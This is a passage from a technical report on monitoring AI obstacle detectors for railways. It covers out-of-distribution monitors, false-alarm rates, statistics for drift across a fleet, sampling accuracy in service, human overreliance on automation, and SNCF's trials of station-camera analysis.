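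Fraunhofer IKS used a foundation model in a monitor called PROWL, which Zeller lists among the institute's contributions to safe.trAIn. Sinhamahapatra, Schwaiger and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Dino*, describe how it works:

1. An expert lists the classes of object that belong in the ODD.
2. The foundation model calculates features for 5 to 20 examples of each class. These stored features are the *prototypes*.
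3. For every pixel of a new picture, PROWL finds the most similar prototype and records the similarity $v$.
4. It rescales the similarities to run from 0 to 1 and subtracts them from 1, so that a high score means an unfamiliar pixel:

$$w = 1 - \frac{v - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}}$$

5. It marks pixels with a score above a threshold, by default 0.55, as unknown.

If the rescaling takes its minimum and maximum from the same picture, as the formula suggests, the least familiar pixel always scores 1. PROWL on its own would then mark something as unknown even in a picture of ordinary track. The researchers therefore combined it with CutLER, a separate model that outlines foreground objects without naming them. An outlined object counts as unknown if most of its pixels do.

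For the railway test, the researchers used RailSem19, a public collection of pictures taken from trains and trams, and listed six classes: train car, platform, rail, fence, person and pole. They found no public railway pictures with unexpected objects, so they used image-generation software to add such objects to the validation pictures. They don't state how many test pictures this produced. To score the result, they divided the overlap between the marked area and the true object by the total area the two cover.

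| Test set | PROWL alone | PROWL with CutLER |
|---|---|---|
| Railway, painted-in objects | 8.0 | 83.3 |
| Road, large unusual objects | 38.5 | 75.2 |
| Road, small obstacles at various distances | 6.8 | 49.2 |

A score of 100 means a perfect match. PROWL alone had a poor railway result because it marked vegetation and buildings, which weren't on the list, as unknown. Even with CutLER, it marked an ordinary car as unknown because cars weren't on the list either. Very dark pictures also caused failures.

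The railway score of 83.3 is encouraging, but the results on road obstacles are a better guide to railway use, since a train driver at 60 km/h has to know about an object hundreds of metres away. The painting method could also have made the railway test easier, because the software replaced an object already in the picture, and an empty stretch of track may have nothing suitable to replace.

Warnings from PROWL call for a different response than warnings from the other monitors. When PROWL marks an object between the rails as unknown, the sensible response is to alert the driver to it, because switching off the obstacle alerts would not help.

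### The runway experiment

To compare the kinds of monitor on one task, Dario and colleagues trained a small object detector to find the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The training collection originally contained 12,212 synthetic pictures made with Google Earth Studio. The researchers checked the aircraft's position and angle for each picture and removed those outside the ODD they had written for the task, which left 7,868 (64 per cent). A monitor trained on the full collection would have treated out-of-scope pictures as familiar.

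Three monitors ran in sequence. The operational design domain (ODD) monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles, the out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor applied the four image-property limits, and the box monitor checked the model's output. The test used 2,212 pictures of 79 other runways, including some outside the ODD. If the model missed the runway or marked one in the wrong place, the whole picture counted as an error.

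The researchers measured the results with three numbers, each a share of all test pictures:

- *Safety gain* is the share on which the model is wrong and a monitor rejects the result.
- *Residual hazard* is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitors accept the result.
- *Availability cost* is the share on which the model is right and a monitor rejects the result.

Without monitors, the model was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the pictures. The last column of the table, which can be calculated from the others, gives the share of rejected pictures on which the model was wrong.

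| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Rejections that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Boxes | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

All three together stopped almost half of the errors, partly because they caught different ones. But they also rejected many pictures in which the model had found the runway correctly, amounting to 31.1 per cent of all pictures. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

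The monitors halved the hazard, but this was only slightly better than rejecting pictures at random. They rejected 40.8 per cent of the pictures and achieved a safety gain of 9.7 per cent. Rejecting the same number at random would have achieved 8.2 per cent. The model was still wrong on 18 per cent of the pictures the monitors accepted. The box monitor was clearly better than chance, but the ODD and image-property monitors barely were.

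That comparison is slightly biased against the ODD monitor. The monitor is meant to enforce the agreed limits, so it should reject an out-of-scope picture even if the model is right about it, but the experiment counts every such rejection against the monitor.

### Corrupted pictures

In a second test, the researchers corrupted the 2,212 pictures with extra brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three levels. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the ODD monitor couldn't detect the changes. The table shows some of the image-property monitor's results.

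| Corruption | Model wrong | Residual hazard | Availability cost | All pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2% | 15.3% | 31.1% | 40.0% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 94.7% |
| Light noise | 31.9% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 99.8% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 100.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 19.4% |

The zeros come from rejecting almost every picture. That is acceptable if the corruption is rare and makes the model unreliable, but with light noise the model was still right on about two-thirds of the pictures.

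Frosted blur is more worrying because it almost doubled the model's errors, yet the monitor rejected 19.4 per cent of the pictures, about the same share as without corruption. Adding the box monitor reduced the residual hazard only to 27.5 per cent. The box monitor did badly on corrupted pictures in general. With heavy noise, the model was wrong on 81.6 per cent of pictures, and the box monitor, which depends on the same internal calculations that the noise disturbs, stopped errors on just 4.7 per cent.

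### Training a monitor on the model's mistakes

If unfamiliarity is a poor guide to errors, a supplier could train the monitor to predict errors directly. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, did this for a model that detects people in everyday photographs. They labelled each training picture by whether the detector had found everyone in it. Their monitor learned to compare the detector's internal values with those of a foundation model, and to treat disagreement as a sign that the detector had missed someone.

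Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3 per cent of the people in the test pictures. With thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, three standard OOD methods raised the figure among accepted pictures only slightly, to between 65.1 and 65.5 per cent. The monitor trained on mistakes raised it to 84.5 per cent. For pictures with rain, snow or fog, the gain was smaller, from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent.

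The comparison favours the new monitor, because the standard methods had no examples of mistakes to learn from. But a simpler monitor trained on the same labels reached 69.1 per cent, so the design also mattered. A railway's main problem would be collecting enough mistakes to train the monitor. A detector that misses 1 per cent of obstacles would have to be shown 100,000 obstacles to produce 1,000 mistakes. The supplier would also have to justify a second trained model, a difficulty that rule-based monitors avoid.

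### What carries over to railways

The runway percentages are weak evidence of how a monitor would perform on a train. The pictures were synthetic, and the test required a more exact outline than a cab alert needs. Every picture also contained one runway, so an empty result was always wrong, whereas most railway pictures contain no obstacle and an empty result is usually right. A box monitor that checks only the objects the model has found cannot flag a person the model misses altogether. It is therefore a poor choice as the only monitor for an obstacle detector, despite its good result in the first runway test.

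The three measurements carry over to railways, and a supplier should report them together. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024), a simulated train without extra checks always halted early because its model kept detecting stop signals that weren't there. The train was safe but made no progress. A supplier that reported only a monitor's residual hazard could hide the same problem.

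The branch line should also copy the researchers' check of training pictures against the written ODD, comparing each picture's time, place and weather with the limits before training either the detector or its monitor. The researchers kept all pictures of the same runway on one side of the split between training and validation, because they are too alike for a fair test. Successive pictures from a train are just as similar, so a railway should split them by stretch of line.

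Railways lack the data for an equivalent experiment. Bätz and colleagues describe public railway datasets as limited in size and in how well they represent real conditions. An operator would probably need a year of recordings from its own line, including frost, low sun and wet rails, to estimate how often a monitor would reject ordinary pictures there.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a monitor that performs far better than those in the runway experiment can produce mostly false alarms, because out-of-scope inputs are rare. Suppose a monitor checks the video from the branch-line train in ten-second windows, and one window in 1,000 is out of scope. The monitor detects 95 per cent of the out-of-scope windows and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of the others.

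| Out of 100,000 windows | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| In scope | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.02} \approx 4.5\%$$

The driver would get about seven false alarms an hour and a real one roughly every three hours. With so many false alarms, the driver would have good reason to stop responding, which is the alarm fatigue that Zimmermann and colleagues warn about.

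Catching more out-of-scope windows would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. Even if the monitor caught every such window, only 4.8 per cent of its alarms would be real. To make half of them real, the supplier would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

The proportion of real alarms also changes from day to day. On a frosty morning when one window in 20 is out of scope, 71 per cent of the same monitor's alarms would be real. An operator could therefore send alarms to the cab only when the forecast or the season makes an unfamiliar picture likely, and store the others for staff to review. This would suit a train whose driver watches the line anyway. On a driverless train, alarms can't wait for later review, so the monitor needs a much lower false-alarm rate from the start.

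### Combining successive pictures

Waiting for three bad readings in a row, as the rule-based monitor does, could reduce these false alarms too. If errors were independent, the probability of three in a row would be 0.02³, or 8 in a million. The monitor would still detect 86 per cent of out-of-scope periods lasting three windows, and about 99 per cent of its alarms would be real.

But an oddly shaped bush can cause false alarms in several windows in a row. Suppose each false alarm has an 80 per cent chance of continuing into the next window. The probability of three in a row is then 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 1.3 per cent. Even if the monitor kept its detection rate of 95 per cent, only about 7 per cent of its alarms would be real.

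Combining frames can correct brief disturbances, such as an insect on the lens or an object that the detector finds in four frames and loses in the fifth, but not an error that stays the same from frame to frame. The bicycle in *RailVQA* produced the same wrong answer 20 times. As a train approaches, the object grows in the picture and may become easier to recognise, but by then there is less distance left for braking. Three ten-second windows would be far too long, because a train at 60 km/h covers 500 metres in those 30 seconds.

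Adding a different source of evidence can help more than adding pictures from the same source. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) propose pairing a neural network with conventional image processing on slow driverless freight trains. The system reports an obstacle if either method finds one, and signals a fault if the two disagree for long. They calculate that three such pairs together could keep the rate of missed obstacles below one in ten million hours. The result depends on the channels failing independently, and they require a statistical test to show this. But fog could blind several cameras at once, whatever software processes the pictures.

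*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls for monitoring over several time spans to catch changes ranging from a sudden lighting failure to slow plant growth. A short run of pictures would not show the growth, but records from many trips would.

### New tasks on familiar pictures

None of these monitors would detect the maintenance department's vegetation survey, because the pictures haven't changed. Their brightness is normal, their features are close to the training average, and the model's internal values stay inside their boxes. PROWL might mark a bush as unknown if nobody had listed vegetation, but it would have done the same before the maintenance department started using the output.

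Under the definition of the model scope, a new task changes the correct answer $\Omega(x)$ from "no obstacle" to, say, "bushes within two metres of the track", but the picture $x$ and the model's calculation $f(x)$ stay the same. A monitor that receives only the picture and the model's internal values therefore gives the same result for both tasks, however accurate it is. It would also give the same result whether the driver was watching the line or had stopped looking.

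## Finding gradual drift across a fleet

Slow changes, such as a growing hedge, rarely trigger an alarm on one train because they are smaller than the ordinary variation between pictures. Bouketta, Niar and Ouarnoughi (2026), in *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems*, call these trend anomalies, where no single observation is abnormal but the values move steadily away from their long-term baseline. *Data drift* is a lasting change in the distribution of operating data compared with the training data.

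Suppose the operator has installed the obstacle detector on 40 trains that each run ten hours a day, and a monitor rejects 2 per cent of ten-second windows as unfamiliar. Plant growth then raises that share to 2.2 per cent. On one train, rejections rise from about seven an hour to eight, but chance alone moves the hourly count by two or three. Across the fleet, the daily count rises by 288, from 2,880 to 3,168. If the windows were independent, that rise would be more than five times the standard deviation of 53. But one bush can affect many windows in a row. If 100 successive windows provide as much information as one independent window, the daily rise is about half a standard deviation, and the operator needs about 90 days of records for the rise to reach five standard deviations.

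An operator can look for drift in six steps:

1. Choose the reference data.
2. Record the scope attributes and the model's outputs on every train.
3. Compare the records by line, season and vehicle.
4. Test whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.
5. Investigate the cause.
6. Decide whether to continue, restrict the use or collect more evidence.

### What to compare

It helps to compare current service data with data from the first full year of approved service, as well as with the training data. Suppliers often include more night pictures or staged obstacles in the training data than normal service would produce. Service data then differ greatly from the training data on the first day, before anything has changed.

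Each reference has to stay fixed. Suppose night running grows from 10 to 30 per cent of operation, by half a percentage point a month. A program that compares each month with the one before would find almost no change in any of the 40 months, even though the share had tripled by the end.

Each train's rule-based monitor already logs most of the data needed for these comparisons. The operator only has to add the detector's score and whether it raised an alert. A log of alarms alone is not enough, because 50 rejections in 1,000 windows is a much higher rate than 50 in 100,000.

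A fleet average can also hide a problem on one train. If a dirty lens doubles one train's rejection rate from 2 to 4 per cent, the average for 40 trains rises only to 2.05 per cent. *Boosting-inspired online learning with transfer for railway maintenance* (2025) scores a maintenance model separately for groups such as high-speed trains in peak season. In two of its ten runs, accuracy dropped notably in one group. Comparing groups helps locate the cause.

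| Where the change appears | Likely cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| One train, on every line | Its camera, lens or computer | Workshop records and a test picture |
| Every train, on one line | Vegetation, lighting or a new structure | Recent pictures of that line |
| The whole fleet, from one date | A software update or new timetable | Software versions and timetable |
| The whole fleet, at the same time each year | The season | The same month in earlier years |

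### The population stability index

The *population stability index* (PSI) compares the share of records in each category with the share in the reference data. If $q_j$ is the reference share of category $j$ and $p_j$ is the current share, then

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_j (p_j-q_j)\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

Banks use the index to check whether current borrowers still resemble the ones whose data was used to build a credit model. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index to a 1994 book by Lewis. In Lewis's example, a value below 0.10 needs no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may require a new model.

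Suppose the supplier has tested the obstacle detector in the dark, and the assessor has accepted night running. The table compares the training data with a full year of operation.

| Light | Training data | Operation | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 70% | 50% | 0.067 |
| Dusk | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Night | 10% | 30% | 0.220 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.287 |

The total is above 0.25, the usual alert level. Day and night both changed by 20 percentage points, but night accounts for 77 per cent of the index because its original share was smaller. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that one small category can dominate the index in this way and cause a false alarm.

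The choice of categories matters as much as the alert level. If the operator had combined dusk and night into one category, the index for the same trips would be 0.17, and there would be no alert. The alert level is only a convention. Yurdakul and Naranjo, in *Statistical properties of the population stability index*, point out that banks use these levels without reference to error rates. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, puts the upper level at 0.2 instead.

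Fixed levels also don't account for the number of records. Potgieter and colleagues simulated data with ten equally common categories. With 50 records, the index exceeded 0.25 in 24 per cent of cases even though nothing had changed. With 500 records and a true index of 0.1, it exceeded 0.25 in only 0.03 per cent. They count the second result as a failure to detect a moderate change. That is a little unfair, because the index had correctly settled near 0.1. The problem is that nobody had worked out whether a change of 0.1 was harmful.

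Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, replaces the fixed level with one that depends on the sample size. For a fixed reference, the operator multiplies the index by the number of independent records and compares the result with a chi-square limit, which is 5.99 for three categories and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. With an index of 0.287, about 21 records are enough to exceed that limit. If the reference is itself a sample, the calculation also has to include its uncertainty. In Ba's example with five categories and two samples of equal size, leaving this out raises the false-alarm rate from 5 to about 31 per cent.

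This correction prevents false alarms in small samples, but with millions of records from a fleet, almost any change will be statistically significant. It is therefore better to agree in advance on how large a change is tolerable, as Potgieter and colleagues propose, for example five percentage points in any category. A railway could base that tolerance on how much testing each condition has had.

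### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

For a continuous measurement such as light in lux, the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* avoids the choice of categories. It calculates the share of records at or below each value in both datasets and takes the largest gap between those shares:

$$D = \max_x |F_{\text{operation}}(x)-F_{\text{reference}}(x)|$$

In the example, 10 per cent of training pictures and 30 per cent of operating pictures are at night brightness or darker, so $D$ is 0.20. The test works only on values with a natural order, so it suits brightness and speed but not the names of railway lines.

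Large samples make this test misleading as well. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) give an example in which a group's share changes from 50 to 50.5 per cent in a sample of 100,000. The change is trivial, but the test rejects stability because the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance is 0.15 per cent. They suggest also reporting the overlap, the share that the two distributions have in common. It is 99.5 per cent in their example and 80 per cent in the night-running example. An operations manager can understand these figures without knowing any statistics.

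### The cumulative-sum chart

A *cumulative-sum chart* looks for a small but lasting shift by adding up how far each new value exceeds the normal level:

$$S_t = \max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-\mu-k)$$

Here $x_t$ is the value for week $t$, $\mu$ is the normal level and $k$ is an allowance for chance. Suppose the monitor's weekly rejection rate averages 2.0 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The operator sets the allowance at 0.1 points and the alarm at a sum of 1.0. If the rate rises permanently to 2.2 per cent, the sum grows by an average of 0.1 a week and reaches the alarm after about ten weeks. Waiting for a single week above 2.6 per cent would take about 44 weeks on average. The change began roughly when the sum was last zero, so staff can check the workshop records from around that date.

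Seasonal changes can easily look like drift on the chart. If trains run from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. and daylight lasts 16 hours in June but eight in December, about half of the December running is outside daylight. A chart that uses the yearly average as its normal level may then raise an alarm every winter. Comparing December with earlier Decembers avoids this, but a new fleet has no data from earlier years. Recalculating the normal level from recent weeks is a bad substitute, because slow drift then becomes part of the normal level.

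Running many tests at once causes further false alarms. If the operator checks five attributes on each of 40 trains every month at a 5 per cent significance level, it should expect ten alarms a month even if nothing has changed. Ba uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported changes at or below 5 per cent. The procedure sorts the 200 probabilities from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 5 per cent times its position divided by 200. That result and all those before it count as changes. If only one train has changed, its probability has to be at most 0.025 per cent.

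### Breach or thin evidence?

Staff have to compare each record with the written limits to find out whether anyone has broken the agreed scope, because an index of 0.29 does not show this. A single night trip with the alerts on would breach the detector's original scope, which allowed only daylight use, but none of the night trips breaches the wider scope in the example.

Drift statistics are poor at finding rare breaches, which a simple count would find at once. Suppose the scope excludes fog, and the share of running that takes place in fog with the alerts on rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The number of breaches has increased tenfold, but the stability index is only 0.02 and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap is 0.009.

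Empty categories can hide breaches too. If the training data contain no night pictures, one night record makes the index infinite, as du Pisanie and colleagues note. Ba reports that companies often set the infinite term to zero or merge categories. On a railway, either remedy could hide the records that show the system running outside its scope. Ba recommends the related Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays finite, though *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* describes it as less sensitive to shifts.

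Even if night running is within scope, there may be little evidence that the detector works well at night. Suppose the supplier tested it on 300 obstacles in the same proportions as the training data, with 210 by day, 60 at dusk and 30 at night, and it found them all. The tests support an overall miss rate of at most about 1 per cent, but for night alone the limit is about 10 per cent. If the share of obstacles that appear at night rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the limit for the new mix is about 3 per cent, so the tests no longer show that the detector meets the 1 per cent target.

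Another 60 night-time obstacles without a miss would bring the limit for the new mix back to about 1 per cent. If the supplier has to meet the target separately at night, it needs another 270.

| What the records show | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts on in an excluded condition | Breach, however low the index | Switch the alerts off there, or have the new use assessed |
| More running in a permitted condition with few tests | Thin evidence within the scope | Test that condition, and limit its use if the target is no longer supported |
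| More running in a permitted, well-tested condition | Drift without a gap in the evidence | Continue and record the new mix |

### Why drift doesn't measure accuracy

The overall miss rate depends on how often each condition occurs and how often the detector misses obstacles in that condition. Input statistics measure only the first. If the detector misses 1 per cent of obstacles in any light, the extra night running doesn't change the overall rate. If it misses 5 per cent at night and 1 per cent otherwise, the overall rate rises from 1.4 to 2.2 per cent. The stability index is 0.29 in both cases. Accuracy can also fall while the index stays the same, for example if the lighting doesn't change but track workers get new jackets that the detector often misses.

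In simulated loan data from du Pisanie and colleagues, the size of the index was a poor indicator of how much a model's output changed. In one test, two customer attributes changed, with index values of 0.10 and 0.20, but their effects largely cancelled out, and the average predicted risk of default moved only from 9.92 to 9.69 per cent. In another test, six attributes changed slightly, each with an index value below 0.03, yet the average predicted risk rose to 10.67 per cent.

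### Losses measured at new locations

The clearest recent railway measurement comes from wheel inspection. In *Damage Detection in Railroad Wheels from Impact-Induced Ultrasonic Measurements*, Shaju, Kumar and colleagues (2026) struck 22 wheelsets with a hammer, half in Pueblo, Colorado, and half in Roanoke, Virginia, and recorded how the ultrasonic vibrations died away. A model then used 109 measured features to classify six positions on each wheelset as healthy or defective. In one test they trained the model on wheels from both sites, and in the other they trained it only on the Pueblo wheels and used it to classify the Roanoke wheels.

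| Source | Measurement | Location included in training | New location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaju and colleagues | Healthy positions recognised | 73% | 6% |
| Shaju and colleagues | Defective positions recognised | 79% | 90% |
| Shaju and colleagues | Average of the two | 76% | 48% |

At the new site, the model labelled almost every wheelset defective. It classified eight of the 11 correctly, but eight were defective, so labelling all of them defective would have done equally well. An operator would probably notice this failure quickly because many healthy wheels would be sent to the workshop.

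The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the move. The Pueblo training set contained only two healthy wheelsets, compared with four or five in the mixed test, so part of the loss may come from having fewer examples. The researchers also tried a simple rule with two features, and thresholds set at either site correctly classified all 11 wheelsets at the other. But they had used data from both sites to choose one of the features, and when they chose it from a single site, the rule classified only eight of 11 correctly. In Roanoke, the healthy wheelsets stood on rails and the defective ones on the ground, which could have made them easier to tell apart.

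The balance between false alarms and missed faults also changed in a simulated power grid. *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection* (2026) tested fault detectors at relay locations where they had not been trained. False alarms rose from 9 to 34 per cent, while missed faults fell from 40 to 32 per cent. A combined score, F1, barely changed, from 0.730 to 0.734. Railways should therefore report misses and false alarms separately after transferring a detector to a new location.

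Some tasks seem to transfer much better. Bätz and colleagues tested models that find the rails in a picture. Their best model, trained only on an older railway dataset, scored 43.2 out of 100 on their new pictures, and further training on the new dataset raised this to just 45.4. Rails look much the same everywhere, which may explain the small difference.

None of these experiments followed one approved model in service as the line, season or sensor changed. Bouketta and colleagues reviewed 68 railway studies and identified the lack of evaluation across fleets, routes and seasons as an important limitation. An operator therefore has to measure the loss of performance on its own trains.

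### Measuring accuracy in service

To measure accuracy, people have to label what is in a sample of pictures. Labelling only the pictures that caused alerts would reveal false alarms but no missed obstacles. A purely random sample is inefficient, because if one picture in 10,000 contains an obstacle, people would have to label about 10,000 pictures for each obstacle they found.

The operator can instead divide the pictures into groups, label a random sample from each, and weight each group's results by the group's size. Suppose a million pictures produced no alert. The detector's score was close to the alert level in 100,000 of them and low in the other 900,000. Staff label 1,000 pictures from each group and find a missed obstacle in five from the first group and none from the second. Each labelled picture in the first group represents 100, so the estimate is 500 pictures with a missed obstacle.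 Without weighting, the estimate would be 2,500. Finding none in 1,000 low-score pictures only limits the rate in that group to about 0.3 per cent, so the group could still contain up to about 2,700 pictures with a missed obstacle.

The groups should also cover each line, light condition and camera type, so that the average doesn't hide a weak result at night. Labellers shouldn't see the detector's answer first, as it could influence theirs. Where night alerts are not yet permitted, the detector can collect pictures in shadow mode. Zeller and colleagues include this step in their development process before a new model may control a train.

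A later sample also has to be comparable with the original test. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) examined a model that assigned sensor readings to one of 95 location segments. After nearly three years underground, its median precision appeared to fall by 47 percentage points. Confusion between neighbouring segments accounted for 21 of those points. Half of the drop occurred because 53 of the 95 segments were missing from the later data but still counted in the score. A railway could make the same mistake by comparing a test full of staged obstacles with a month in which hardly any appeared.

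An independent sensor can help find missed obstacles with less labelling. Suppose a lidar finds objects on the track, staff confirm 200 of them, and the camera-based detector missed ten of those 200. The detector's estimated miss rate is 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 9 per cent. The true rate may be higher, because objects that both sensors missed, perhaps in thick fog, don't appear in the comparison. Emergency braking and obstacle detectors at level crossings can provide more cases to check.

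Drivers should be able to save the last 30 seconds of video with one button when they see an obstacle that the detector has missed. The number of reports is not a miss rate, because busy drivers won't report everything and a reminder from management may double the total. But drivers' comments can reveal factors that a comparison of recorded attributes would miss. For example, a driver may mention that alerts have come later since the workshop fitted a new windscreen, when nobody had thought to record the type of windscreen.

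## Detecting new tasks and excessive reliance

The train's sensors, the picture monitors and the fleet statistics still give normal readings if the maintenance department starts using the branch-line detector's output to plan bush cutting, or if a driver stops watching the line. To find such breaches, the operator needs records of who uses the output and what they do with it.

At least four kinds of change leave the input looking normal:

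- Advice becomes the decision, for example when an inspector signs off a tool's results without checking them.
- Another system receives the output. An IT team might connect the detector to a program that schedules track work, so that nobody reads the results first.
- A different group starts using the tool, such as security staff who search the train's pictures for trespassers.
- Staff use a general-purpose assistant for safety work. An engineer might ask a chatbot whether the safety case allows alerts at dusk.

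### What a cancelled check does to the risk

Suppose a railway divides its track into 10,000 sections, 50 of which have a defect. An inspection tool finds 45 of the defects and misses 5. Inspectors then check every section that the tool has passed and catch 80 per cent of the remaining defects, or 4 of the 5, which leaves 1 defect in the track.

If staff cancel the manual checks, 5 defects remain, five times as many as with the checks. The model has not changed and the tool misses 10 per cent of defects in both cases, so testing the tool alone would not reveal the difference.

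Cancelling the checks can look sensible to a manager. If the tool also raises 100 false alarms, it passes 9,855 sections, and the inspectors find defects in only four of them, which is more than 2,400 checks for each defect found. Unless an application condition specifies the checks, the manager may not know that the safety case depends on them.

Checking a random tenth of the passed sections would be a poor compromise. It would find 0.4 defects per round on average and miss 4.6. The checks would help the railway estimate the tool's miss rate over many rounds, but would hardly reduce the risk.

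The checks can also get worse even if nobody cancels them. If inspectors come to expect the tool to be right and catch only 40 per cent of the remaining defects, 3 stay in the track. The work orders would still show every check as complete.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished three ways people go wrong with automation. *Misuse* is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor the automation badly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse. *Abuse* happens when designers automate a function, or managers introduce the automation, without properly considering the effect on human performance.

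Parasuraman and Riley use "misuse" to mean relying too much on automation, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. A driver who looks up less after months of correct alerts is misusing the detector. The vegetation survey is a new task, and it involves misuse only if the maintenance staff trust the results too much. A manager who tells drivers to brake only on an alert commits abuse, even if every driver follows the rule. Parasuraman and Riley point out that abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so retraining the drivers won't help if the rule is the problem.

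They also report that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers chose the alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition is. A driver who hears seven false alarms an hour might well turn the sound down. Disuse can be as dangerous as overreliance, because in both cases the driver and the detector no longer catch each other's mistakes.

### Signs in the records

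| Sign | Record that shows it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A new account or department receives the output | Access list and log-in records | A new employee has replaced someone |
| Requests arrive at exact intervals, day and night | Log of connections to other software | A backup program is copying the data |
| Queries or exports fall outside the approved task | Query and export log | A training course or an authorised trial |
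| Staff no longer perform a required check | Work orders and test-equipment logs | The line was closed |
| Staff accept nearly all the advice | The tool's advice next to the final decision | The advice was correct |
| Reviews are very short | Times at which staff open and close each case | The cases were easy |
| Drivers brake only after an alert | The train's data recorder next to the alert log | An update made the alerts come earlier |

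The first three signs are the easiest to detect, because software can check each account, connection and query against the approved list every day. Software can't track how a file is used after someone exports it, so the operator also has to ask recipients what they use it for.

Whether a high acceptance rate is suspicious depends on how often the tool is wrong. In the track example, careful inspectors agree with the tool on 99.96 per cent of the sections it has passed, and inspectors who sign without looking agree on 100 per cent, a difference too small to notice on a chart. The number of missed defects that the inspectors find is a better guide. If careful inspectors find an average of 4 per round, with random variation, the chance that they find none in a given round is about 2 per cent, and two such rounds in a row are very unlikely.

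The acceptance rate becomes informative sooner for a tool that makes more mistakes. If 2 per cent of its advice is wrong and a careful reviewer notices every error, the chance that the reviewer accepts 50 pieces of advice in a row is still 36 per cent, but the chance of accepting 300 in a row is only 0.2 per cent. A supervisor should therefore not draw conclusions from a single week without rejections.

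Review times are mainly useful for identifying inadequate checks. If a picture takes ten seconds to load and examine, a three-second review was too short. A two-minute review proves little, because the log records only how long the picture was open, not whether anyone looked at it. The operator can learn more by adding pictures with known defects to the queue. Inspectors who catch 80 per cent of defects should find about 16 of 20 known defects.

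The operator can compare when drivers brake with when the alert comes. Suppose drivers braked before the alert in 30 of 50 encounters in the first year but in only 10 of 50 in the third. They may have started to wait for the alert, or the alert may now come earlier. Their distance from the obstacle when they brake helps to distinguish these explanations. If drivers used to brake 400 metres away and now brake at 300 metres in similar light and at similar speeds, an earlier alert can't explain the change.

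### A list of permitted uses at SNCF

Comparing use with a list of approved uses works only if such a list exists. The French railway company SNCF had one set by law when it tested AI analysis of station cameras around the Paris 2024 Olympics. *Artificial intelligence-related applications for railway security* (2025), from the International Union of Railways (UIC), describes the trials. The law allowed eight uses: detecting intrusions, abnormal crowds, crowd movements, abandoned objects, movement in the wrong direction, fires, people on the ground, and weapons. SNCF tested the first four and left out the others for reasons that included immature technology and a likely high rate of false alerts.

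Each deployment also needed authorisation from a prefect, the French state's local representative, which lasted at most a month. SNCF let only its three-person project team and the supplier change the settings. Eight operators received the alerts in their usual video software. Their two hours of training included half an hour on data protection and half an hour on ethics. Activity logs recorded what the users and the system did. Another transport operator could copy the monthly limit by making access rights expire, so that someone regularly has to explain what a department still needs the output for.

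The operators liked the tool. When SNCF asked them for ideas, their suggestions included searching for people with similar clothes, which French law didn't allow, and detecting violence, which the law on the trials didn't allow. SNCF also found that the crowd-density alerts were of little interest for security but potentially useful to station managers. None of this was a breach, because the operators only made suggestions and UIC doesn't report that station managers used the alerts. But it shows that people who find a tool helpful can create pressure to widen its scope. With a list, SNCF could recognise each suggestion as a new use before anyone tried it.

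The trials also show that a low response rate can look like neglect but have an innocent explanation. During the Olympics, operators handled 61 per cent of 989 alerts in real time, but 99 per cent of those that came in working hours. Most of the alerts not handled in real time came at night, when the operators were off duty and maintenance crews were working in areas that the system treated as forbidden. For the Paralympics, SNCF switched the analysis off from 00:30 to 04:30, and the share handled in real time rose to 84 per cent.

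Operators also used their own judgment when reviewing the system's alerts, finding only 21 of the 208 abandoned-object alerts they handled relevant to security. The trials are weaker evidence on detecting breaches, because UIC describes the activity logs but doesn't describe any audit that searched them for unapproved use.

### General-purpose assistants in safety work

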